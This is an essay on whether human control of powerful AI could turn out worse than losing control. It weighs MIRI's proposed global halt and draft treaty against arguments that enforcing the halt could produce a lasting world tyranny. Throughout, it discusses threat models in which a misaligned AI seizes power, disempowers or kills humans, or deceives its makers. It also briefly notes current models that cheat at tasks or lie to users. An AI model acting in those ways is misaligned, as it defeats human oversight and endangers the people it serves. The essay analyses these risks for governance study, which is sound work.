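# Could successful control of powerful AI be worse than losing control of it?

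## Controlled and uncontrolled futures: what is being compared

Some futures in which people keep control of advanced artificial intelligence may be no better than some in which they lose it, although most research on the dangers of AI treats losing control as the disaster to avoid. Suppose that the major powers sign a treaty against dangerous AI. Inspectors count the chips, nobody builds a system that could escape human control, and over some decades the agency that enforces the treaty grows into a world police force that watches everybody and that nobody can vote out. Now suppose instead that an AI system takes power against its makers' intentions and keeps it for good, but mostly leaves people alone. They live well, with enough to eat, friends, families and work if they want it, but they have no say in where civilisation goes next. It is far from obvious that the first future, in which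 humans kept control of AI, is better than the second.

Futures in which humans control powerful AI differ enormously from one another, and so do futures in which humans lose control of it. The comparison between the two groups gets less attention than one might expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a common view among people who expect AI far smarter than humans, which is that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intended. Anyone who holds that view has little reason to examine the differences within each group.

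### Kinds of control

Control here means that humans decide whether and how to build and use the most powerful AI, through a state, a company, a coalition or a treaty. Those humans need not be numerous, elected or kind, so a dictator whose AI systems obey him perfectly has control.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sorted the possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and they regard human extinction as the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. In their preferred scenario, governments build the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI development (an "Off Switch") and later use them in a worldwide Halt, possibly for decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control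 over AI development everywhere. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, with private companies in the lead. Under Threat of Sabotage, states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to wreck them. The two researchers rated each scenario for four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
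| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgements, and other analysts would fill in the cells differently. The last column is relevant to the treaty turned police state. Barnett and Scher use "bad lock-in" to mean that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global authoritarian regime. They rate their own favoured scenario "mid" for lock-in, no better than leaving AI development to the companies. They rate the US National Project, the clearest case of one state's dominance, "high" for both lock-in and loss of control, so in their view a bid for control can lead to either outcome.

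The table omits two further kinds of control. One company could end up owning the only AI systems that matter, or one person or a small group could use AI to seize power over everyone else, which is called human takeover. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the ways a national project could go wrong, so one country's dominance may easily turn into one person's rule. Any of these arrangements can become enforced control, meaning control that relies on force. This includes the treaty, because signatories consent to its limits but holdouts may face surveillance, sanctions, sabotage or war.

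### Kinds of failure

The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts of existential risk worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that leave humans alive as they do about extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, gives the example of a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

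Humans can also lose control without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes humans gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work those systems used to need people for. Co-author David Duvenaud said in an 80,000 Hours interview that this could happen even if every AI system were aligned to some person or group. That would still count here as loss of control, because nobody would control the overall direction even though people controlled each system.

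The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains what people lose in these cases by separating two meanings of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions, and Bales is most interested in one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life. Illegitimate power over others always comes at someone's expense, but power to do things need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and other people get healthier.

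The distinction between power to do things and power over people means that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, which concerns only power to do things. Concluding that humans will lose power requires a further claim, either that the AI systems will also dominate people or that the way they get or use their resources will leave people worse off. Bales thinks both are quite possible. An AI system might seek to direct human labour or to make sure that nobody switches it off. But he notes that trade might serve those purposes better than force, and that a system with modest, short-term goals would have little reason to steer civilisation. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case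 for expecting those is speculative.

He names three ways in which humans could lose out. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to make a decent day-to-day life. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a species, when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. (Bales treats extinction separately, though it would plausibly bring disenfranchisement with it.)

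The terms give an awkward result when applied to the two futures at the start. The easygoing AI ruler disenfranchises humanity completely but incapacitates hardly anyone. It may also dominate people, since on one view Bales discusses, a ruler with unaccountable power dominates others even without using it. The police state dominates nearly everybody and could incapacitate a great many, yet it does not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because he counts "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. Much of the writing on AI takeover centres on disenfranchisement, and a reader who measured only that would have to count the police state as a success. Bales mostly declines to say how bad each kind of loss is, but he notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from the loss of democratic control.

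### A scale, and whose good it measures

Comparing futures this different requires a common scale. On the scale used here, 1 is a decent human-run future that is free, prosperous and tolerably governed. A future with nothing of value in it, such as a dead Earth or a galaxy full of machinery in which nobody feels anything, is 0. Futures where suffering outweighs whatever is good fall below 0. The numbers don't measure anything by themselves, but assigning them forces people to state their assumptions.

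*Beyond Existential Risk* notes that society under a permanently stable global dictatorship could fall anywhere on this scale, from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. The same is true of society under an AI ruler. "Human tyranny" and "AI takeover" therefore each cover futures that vary in value, and the two ranges may overlap.

A future can also be worth more than 1. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares futures with the best one we could feasibly reach. He puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the risk of not surviving reduces expected value by 2% of the best future's value (a 20% chance of losing 10%), while the shortfall among survivors reduces it by 72% (an 80% chance of missing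 90%), 36 times as much. If MacAskill is roughly right, a regime that permanently preserved a merely decent world would still lose most of the value that was possible.

The ranking can also reverse depending on whose good the scale measures. If only people alive now count, the comparison is about how they would fare over the coming decades. Few outcomes are worse for them than being killed by an AI, so a dull life under surveillance, with enough to eat, may look clearly preferable. If all future people count, how long a regime lasts can matter more than how it treats its first subjects, and a permanent tyranny looks much worse than one that falls after a lifetime.

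Counting digital minds (computer systems with experiences or interests that matter morally) changes the comparison further. A human-run world in which people prosper by mistreating enormous numbers of such minds might score 1 if only humans count, but far below 0 if digital minds count too. Counting them can also raise the value of an AI-run future. In his *Shortform* posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argues that even AIs that do not share human goals will probably be conscious and will share many human moral concepts, so he sees little reason to consider them less deserving of life and liberty. If he is right, a future in which AI systems flourish and humans have dwindled has some value. If such systems feel nothing, that future may be worth 0, and nobody currently knows which is true.

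### Outcomes and policies

The question of whether controlling powerful AI would be better than losing control of it compares outcomes. People often confuse it with the question of whether anyone should try to enforce control, which is about a policy that could lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. Enforcement might succeed and bring a mild treaty regime or a tyranny, or it might provoke a war and still fail. If nobody tries to enforce control, an AI system may take over, or alignment may turn out to be easy and the feared takeover may never happen.

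A person can believe that a lasting police state would be worse than a kindly AI ruler and still support a treaty, because they think the police state is unlikely and the kindly AI ruler even less likely. A person can also fear loss of control and still oppose a policy meant to prevent it. Barnett and Scher think loss of control would probably kill everyone, but they reject the US National Project, which aims to keep AI under control, as unacceptably dangerous.

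*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of a safety policy that makes the future worse in expectation. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If the future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is 0.99. With the government, the expected value is 0.95. Anyone who cared only about the chance of avoiding catastrophe would choose the government, even though this lowers expected value by 0.04.

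The essay splits the effect of any action into two parts. Write P for the chance of avoiding catastrophe if one does nothing special, and K for the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. Write P′ and K′ for the same quantities if one acts. The gain from acting is then

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first term is the action's gain from making catastrophe less likely, here +0.01. The second is its effect on the quality of the future if catastrophe is avoided, here −0.05. These figures are assumed, and a larger extinction risk would reverse the answer.

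The LessWrong post *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely (I)* also argues that an intervention's value depends on how good the future is if people survive, as well as on how much it raises the chance of survival. This holds even if a surviving future is worth a great deal and a lost one almost nothing. The post adds that people who considered only the chance of survival would not go badly wrong. That seems less safe to assume for enforced control than for most safety work, because the machinery that enforces control is likely to be part of the government afterwards.

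The formula also assigns catastrophe a value of 0. That is reasonable for a plague that kills everyone, but with AI the value of failure is disputed. Assessing enforced control therefore requires estimating the value of success, the value of failure and the probability of each, all of which enforcement could change. For example, a failed attempt might leave an AI in charge of a world already wrecked by war.

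### Best, average and marginal worlds

Someone who is clear about the outcomes and the policies can still compare the wrong worlds. The clearest treatment of this mistake is an argument in a comment thread. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson (2025) asked whether it would be worse for a human to use AI to take over the world or for an AI to do it. He argued that we should compare the sort of human who would actually seize power with the sort of AI that would, rather than the average person with the average AI system. He leaned towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

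In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, one commenter argued that the decision whether to work on alignment should depend on how the average world with human-controlled AI compares with the average AI-controlled world. People usually start, the commenter said, by asking what it would take for the future to go really well by their own standards. Human control of AI is probably part of the answer, but that question considers only the best human-run futures, and nobody gets to choose one of those. The commenter was not even confident that control of the world by the US government would be good, so the doubt extends well beyond would-be dictators.

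A reply refined this by limiting the comparison to worlds where people just barely solved alignment and worlds where they just barely didn't, because one more researcher or one more clause in a treaty makes a difference only near that boundary. It makes none where alignment was going to work anyway or was hopeless. An AI that takes over after a narrow failure is more likely to have kept some human values.

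An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose human-run futures have an average value of 0.8 and AI-run futures 0.1, because most AI rulers want nothing that people would recognise as good. Judged by these averages, keeping control gains 0.7. But suppose that in the near misses the AI kept enough of human values to make its future worth 0.5, while the narrow successes, which leave power with a few frightened people, are worth 0.6. Turning a near miss into a narrow success then gains only 0.1.

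Trammell made the general argument before the thread did, in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). The future could be very valuable on average and still be bad in the worlds where someone had narrowly averted a particular disaster, such as a world-ending war. Perhaps humans will become steadily more peaceful, or perhaps rage and cruelty will always return. An asteroid threatens both sorts of world equally, but a world-ending war is likelier in the violent sort, so efforts to prevent such wars disproportionately save violent worlds. If those worlds had futures worse than nothing, the war would prevent a worse outcome. The corresponding worry about enforced control is that it makes the most difference in worlds where states distrust each other and somebody keeps trying to build the forbidden system, and those may be the worlds where the enforcers turn harsh and stay that way.

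The marginal comparison doesn't automatically favour giving up control, though. AI that is almost aligned might produce a worse future than AI that is far from aligned, and one commenter on Trammell's post thought his reasoning should make researchers warier of approaches that risk producing "almost aligned" AI. Alignment work may also improve the futures that AI runs, a point conceded in the reply to Davidson's note, so it can be worth doing even when it fails to keep humans in charge.

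A harder problem is that nobody knows where the boundary lies. Another participant in the LessWrong thread thought Davidson's conclusion was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. When Davidson asked whether the difficulty affected how bad a takeover would be or only how likely, the participant said both, because whatever makes an AI system's values hard to shape also makes them worse if it takes power. If alignment is very hard, near misses with partly human values may be rare, and most AI systems able to take over would have goals that give no weight to people.

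## The case that loss of control is the worst outcome

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that losing control of advanced AI would be worse than nearly anything people could do with AI they controlled. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued this for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes what governments would have to do in response and includes a draft treaty.

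The case has four premises: superintelligence built soon would probably be misaligned, it would win any struggle with humans, nearly everything of value would be lost, and nobody could undo the loss.

### Why MIRI expects the worst

A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the weights well enough to say for certain why a system made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can edit them to install a chosen goal. Meanwhile, these systems keep getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks.

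Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and some models cheat at their tasks or lie to users. The hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake, which leaves developers no way to practise.

The premise that superintelligence would win is close to true by definition, because the draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The claim that a company might build it soon needs more support, and for this the researchers point to AI that does AI research. Once systems can automate that work, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. People outside MIRI also doubt that humans would prevail. According to VOA's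 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

An AI outside human control might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival AI. People might also die as a side effect of the AI using the world for goals that gave no weight to human survival.

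This view rests on the claim that even a dreadful human-run future leaves a chance of a better one later, while an AI takeover destroys that chance. Scher and colleagues accept that AI which remains a tool could bring unprecedented catastrophes. It could tempt a nuclear power to strike first, help terrorists design a plague, or let a police state watch everyone. But they think humanity can probably survive all of these, and that AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity is a greater and less reversible danger. People who live through a war or a dictatorship may have grandchildren who rebuild. If AI kills everyone, no one is left to rebuild, and if some people survive a takeover, they have little hope of winning anything back from an opponent that outthinks them at every step.

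### Testing the premises

Only the loss of value and the impossibility of correction matter to whether loss of control is the *worst* outcome, because they determine how bad a takeover would be. Misalignment and humanity's defeat determine how likely a takeover is.

MIRI considers catastrophe much more likely than most experts do. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

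The evidence from today's systems doesn't settle this. A chatbot that users can trick into misbehaving shows that its makers control it poorly, but it doesn't by itself show that a more capable system would have lasting goals and seize power to achieve them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that developers are failing to solve alignment in time. To the main rival hope, that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, they reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason to feel unsafe, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of disaster. The researchers don't ask for near-certainty, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, given that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

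A superintelligence would be certain to win by definition, but weaker systems fall outside that definition. A misaligned AI somewhat short of superintelligence might try to take power and fail, which would alert everybody. MIRI's researchers would not rely on such a warning, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities.

Extinction looks like the least secure of the four premises. Scher and colleagues themselves say only that permanent disempowerment would "plausibly" lead to it. An AI securely in power could stop humans from building a rival by confiscating their computer chips, much as the draft treaty would do to a disobedient state, and would not need to kill anyone. Whether people would die as a side effect depends on how much of the world the AI wants to use and how little it would give up by leaving them some of it. Even if everyone died, nearly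 all value would be lost only if whatever came afterwards had little value of its own, which depends on the unsettled question of digital minds.

### If people survive the takeover

If an AI took over permanently but humanity survived, as it would under a human tyrant, loss of control might still be worse because it would be irreversible. People could not vote out or overthrow a superintelligence that governed them badly.

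But the same paper describes a human regime that may be just as hard to remove. If a company solved alignment and built an obedient superintelligence, Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little to prevent "permanent authoritarian lock-in". They use this to argue that their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the current path. That seems a reasonable argument for the treaty, but it weakens the asymmetry between human and AI rule. In both cases, the superintelligence makes a bad ruler impossible to remove, and it may not matter much whether it obeys somebody. So if takeover leaves people alive, MIRI's case for *delaying* superintelligence still holds fairly well, because people in a world without one can still change course. The case for preferring a superintelligence under human control to one that rules by itself is much weaker, and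 depends on who the humans are.

The loss worth accepting from a halt on AI development also changes. Suppose that without a halt there is a probability p of an AI takeover worth v, and that otherwise the future is a decent human-run one, worth 1 on the scale used earlier. Doing nothing then has an expected value of (1 − p) + pv. Suppose a halt would certainly prevent takeover but would lower the value of the future by c, perhaps because the enforcing bodies never give up their powers. The halt is better when c is less than p(1 − v). The table gives the largest acceptable loss as a share of the future's value.

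| Chance of takeover without a halt | Takeover leaves nothing (v = 0) | Takeover leaves half (v = 0.5) | Takeover leaves most (v = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 9% |

If we drop the extinction premise and assume that people under AI rule would keep half of what matters, someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely can still accept a halt that makes the future more than 40% worse. For someone who thinks takeover is 10% likely, a halt that made the future 5% worse, the figure assumed for the world government in the bioterrorism example, would only break even.

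The calculation leaves out risks on both sides. Without a halt, a handful of people might end up with an obedient superintelligence, so the calculated value of doing nothing is probably too high. But a real halt could fail or start a war, which counts against halting.

### How the proposed halt would work

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore starts with both countries and aims to cover everyone. The two would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body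 that runs the system day to day.

The central rule limits how much computation goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. The researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training, and inspectors can count operations. They chose numbers as a starting point for negotiation:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time to reach this size on 16 H100 chips |
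|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors from both countries must approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology | More than two years |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. The ban would restrict developers immediately, because those building near-frontier models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not greatly improve them through further training.

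Under the draft treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's specialised H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to find its clusters, register them and move the chips if necessary, though private owners can keep them. After that, the treaty depends on finding undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, that 1,000 is uncertain, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes clusters just over the treaty's limit. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print them.

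After finding the chips, inspectors would still need to check what their owners do with them. They would watch the facilities in person and through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

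The treaty's limits on research are its most unusual part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these limits but think they are necessary, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need permission. The treaty would restrict work on better general training methods, on ways to train models across scattered chips, and on better AI chips, but research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Governments would interview former AI researchers, keep track of their jobs and put auditors into some organisations. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff by Scher and colleagues' count, which makes this sound manageable. They concede, though, that a few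 people trying a different approach on ordinary computers could escape notice, and that an authoritarian government might abuse the power to track researchers.

A country that suspects cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site, with access within 24 hours. The Executive Council must agree unanimously, so while its only members are the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. In practice, each would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

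### When a state refuses

Countries outside the treaty would have trouble getting AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence may act without the council's prior approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and it may not seek territory or regime change. Members promise not to retaliate, but states that never joined have made no such promise, and they are among the most likely targets.

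Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same risk in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They write that signatories may have to use military force against a state determined to press ahead, and that saving the human race would justify limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate". They want the threat to be so clear that nobody tests it. They expect few holdouts, because any leader who understood the danger would want the ban too. They also point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but hasn't used them.

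They do imagine one leader who might go ahead, who believes AI has a 95% chance of bringing its maker great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think this leader has misread the evidence. But many experts put the risk at around 10%, which is far closer to this leader's estimate than to MIRI's. A government that accepted mainstream expert opinion could still be the holdout. It would have little fear of superintelligence, so the coalition would have to deter it with the threat of an attack.

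MIRI's researchers do count war and authoritarian lock-in as costs, as Barnett and Scher's ratings show. Barnett and Scher reject the US National Project because it would have to stay ahead of rivals, avoid a war with them, keep its AI aligned and prevent a power grab at home. Light-Touch seems unstable to them because governments will not leave such an important technology to companies for long. Threat of Sabotage needs an unusual level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. That leaves the Halt, although they describe it as difficult to achieve, slow to deliver AI's benefits and incomplete as a strategy.

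Their low rating for war under the Halt makes sense if nearly every important state joins willingly. But enforcing the halt through Protective Actions against a determined holdout with nuclear weapons would be a threat of sabotage, so the risk of war should presumably be rated closer to the "high" they gave that scenario.

### Coordination in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to far less than this. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that month, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue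 to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI always under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. The details of the warning channel were still undecided then, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump's position is unclear, because Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said both leaders wanted regulations.

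The most definite result concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a binding agreement would leave both countries free to train systems of any size, so it would do little to reduce the danger that worries MIRI.

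The warning channel fits MIRI's plans better. Scher and colleagues recommend setting up hotlines between the two governments right away, and they expect any real treaty to grow in stages out of such confidence-building. Chip policy, however, is moving away from cooperation. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Under the draft treaty, the two countries would inspect each other's data centres. One member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, did call that month for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027.

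MIRI's researchers also think that the longer a halt is delayed, the harsher it would have to be. The draft polices training and mostly leaves people free to use existing models, based on an August 2025 assumption that those models could not do much to advance AI research themselves. Once models can, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

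## The case that enforcing control could produce a global tyranny

Some opponents of a long halt agree with MIRI's researchers that it would have to cover the whole world and that inspectors would need increasingly intrusive powers to enforce it. They see these requirements as a reason not to start.

The argument has four premises. The first is that a halt to AI development can last only if somebody enforces it everywhere. The second is that as computing gets cheaper, the enforcers have to reach further into ordinary life. The third is that somebody could capture an organisation with that much reach. The fourth is that once a captured organisation governs the whole world, no outside rival remains to bring it down. People who argued against an AI pause in 2023 relied heavily on the first two. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued for the last two in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter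 of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

### How far enforcement would have to reach

If most countries stop developing AI, one that continues might become far richer than the rest, and its lead would grow the longer the others wait. Such temptations are hard to remove. Governments have tried several times to eliminate tax havens, which survive because each one profits from staying open, and advanced AI would probably be much more profitable. A halt of several decades would therefore probably need worldwide enforcement, but that isn't the same as a world government. States already hold each other to many rules through treaties, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think treaties would fail here.

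Enforcement might have to become more intrusive as training needs less computing, because inspectors searching for clusters would miss a model being trained on a single chip. One H100 chip would need about 30 years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty. But if training methods keep improving threefold each year, the rate given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one chip could train an equally good model in about 14 months after three years of progress, and in about seven weeks after five.

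The enforcers could respond by keeping better methods from spreading, which would mean policing what programmers publish and say to each other. The draft treaty's limits on research are a first step towards this. Or they could track individual chips and eventually ordinary computers. Either way, they would be watching people as well as data centres.

How soon this would happen depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, which nobody knows. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations doesn't in itself make it dangerous, since developers had passed that level by mid-2025 and humans are still in charge. The problem arises when a few chips are enough for a dangerous model. A halt would presumably slow the fall in the number of chips needed, because researchers find some of their better methods by running large experiments. If the dangerous level is high and progress slows,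 inspectors might not have to look beyond data centres for decades. If it is low, the opponents are right that a lasting halt would need something close to a police state.

### How the enforcers might become the rulers

Caplan expects that a world government, if one ever comes, will begin democratically rather than through a military takeover, much as the European Economic Community grew into the European Union. In his example, countries get tired of negotiating a separate treaty for every environmental problem and sign one broad treaty instead. Its members put economic pressure on holdouts, and a global agency takes charge. Environmental rules affect the whole economy, so the agency takes over much of what national governments used to run. An AI agency could grow in the same way, because banks, hospitals and armies all depend on computers, and a body that can switch off any data centre has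 some power over all of them.

Caplan sees at least a modest chance that a democratic world government would then turn totalitarian. He writes that the risk of totalitarianism goes up whenever a large movement accepts that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. MIRI's researchers ask people to believe something like this about superintelligence, and that risk would remain even if they were right about the danger.

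He concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he doubts that doom is often real, because few of the problems that people once called intolerable turned out to be so, and many were better than the alternative. He concludes that moderation and inaction are underrated. This record seems like weak evidence about superintelligence. His main example is poverty, and a country that chooses a bad policy on poverty can try another one later, whereas the dispute about superintelligence is largely about whether anyone would get a second try.

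Capture could also undo the halt itself. Whoever took over the agency would be very well placed to restart AI development in private, because they would know where every large cluster was and which researchers could use it, and would have the legal power to stop everybody else. The resulting tyranny might well then lose control of its AI. Caplan points out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade. An engineer who suspected that the regime's new AI system was deceiving its makers might keep quiet.

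### A world with no outside

Caplan's most original claim is that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders no longer wanted to accept the harm it caused. The Soviet Union moderated after Stalin died and China after Mao did, but he denies that economic failure forced either to reform. Both regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In Germany, Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis.

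They changed their minds largely because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier, and senior officials saw this at first hand. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from abroad and falls behind until its neighbours can overwhelm it. A world regime would not face this choice, and it could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals to overtake it.

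Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar point in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. She said that rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a sole world power would have no rivals. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving to another country.

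The historical evidence is thin. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically one observation. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a lasting world tyranny would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, which no totalitarian state has come close to doing.

Caplan also thinks better surveillance, which most people picture when they worry about an enforced halt, would do little to make a tyranny last, because totalitarian states could already keep a population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. If he is right, cameras and chip inspectors would make a captured regime more unpleasant, but how long it lasted would depend more on whether it had rivals and whether its rulers could find loyal successors.

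He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that his numbers involve guesswork. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and 25% if it falls to one. In a post at Econlib (2008), he repeated the 5% estimate and warned that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily be preparing a greater one.

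The rule from the previous section, that a halt is worthwhile if c is less than p(1 − v), allows a rough comparison with the risk of AI takeover. Suppose that a halt requires a single world government and so raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 5% to 25%. If such a tyranny is worth 0 and takes up the whole future, c is 0.2. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would leave nothing of value should then accept the halt only if they put the chance of takeover above 20%. If the tyranny is bad enough to be worth −1, the threshold rises to 40%. But if the halt leaves the world's countries independent, Caplan's figures imply that c is close to zero. His conditional estimates aren't estimates of cause and effect, so this is only a sanity check. On his numbers, this case against a halt depends almost entirely on whether a halt needs one government or an agreement between many.

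### What has happened since the 2023 debate

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. They were debating a fairly narrow pause, in which governments would ban models that took more computation to train than GPT-4, then the leading model, while smaller models would stay legal or go through something like drug approval.

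Opponents of a pause predicted at the time that a temporary one would tend to become indefinite, since nobody could prove that a new system was safe. Two years later, MIRI's draft treaty did envisage a halt that could last decades. This shows that advocates now ask for more, but it is weaker evidence of what governments would do with a short pause.

Opponents also expected the major powers not to agree on an international pause. So far they look right, since the talks between the United States and China in late 2026 came nowhere near an agreement. The falling cost of training also fits their predictions. Their central claim, that a system for enforcing a global halt would become tyrannical, is untested because nobody has built one.

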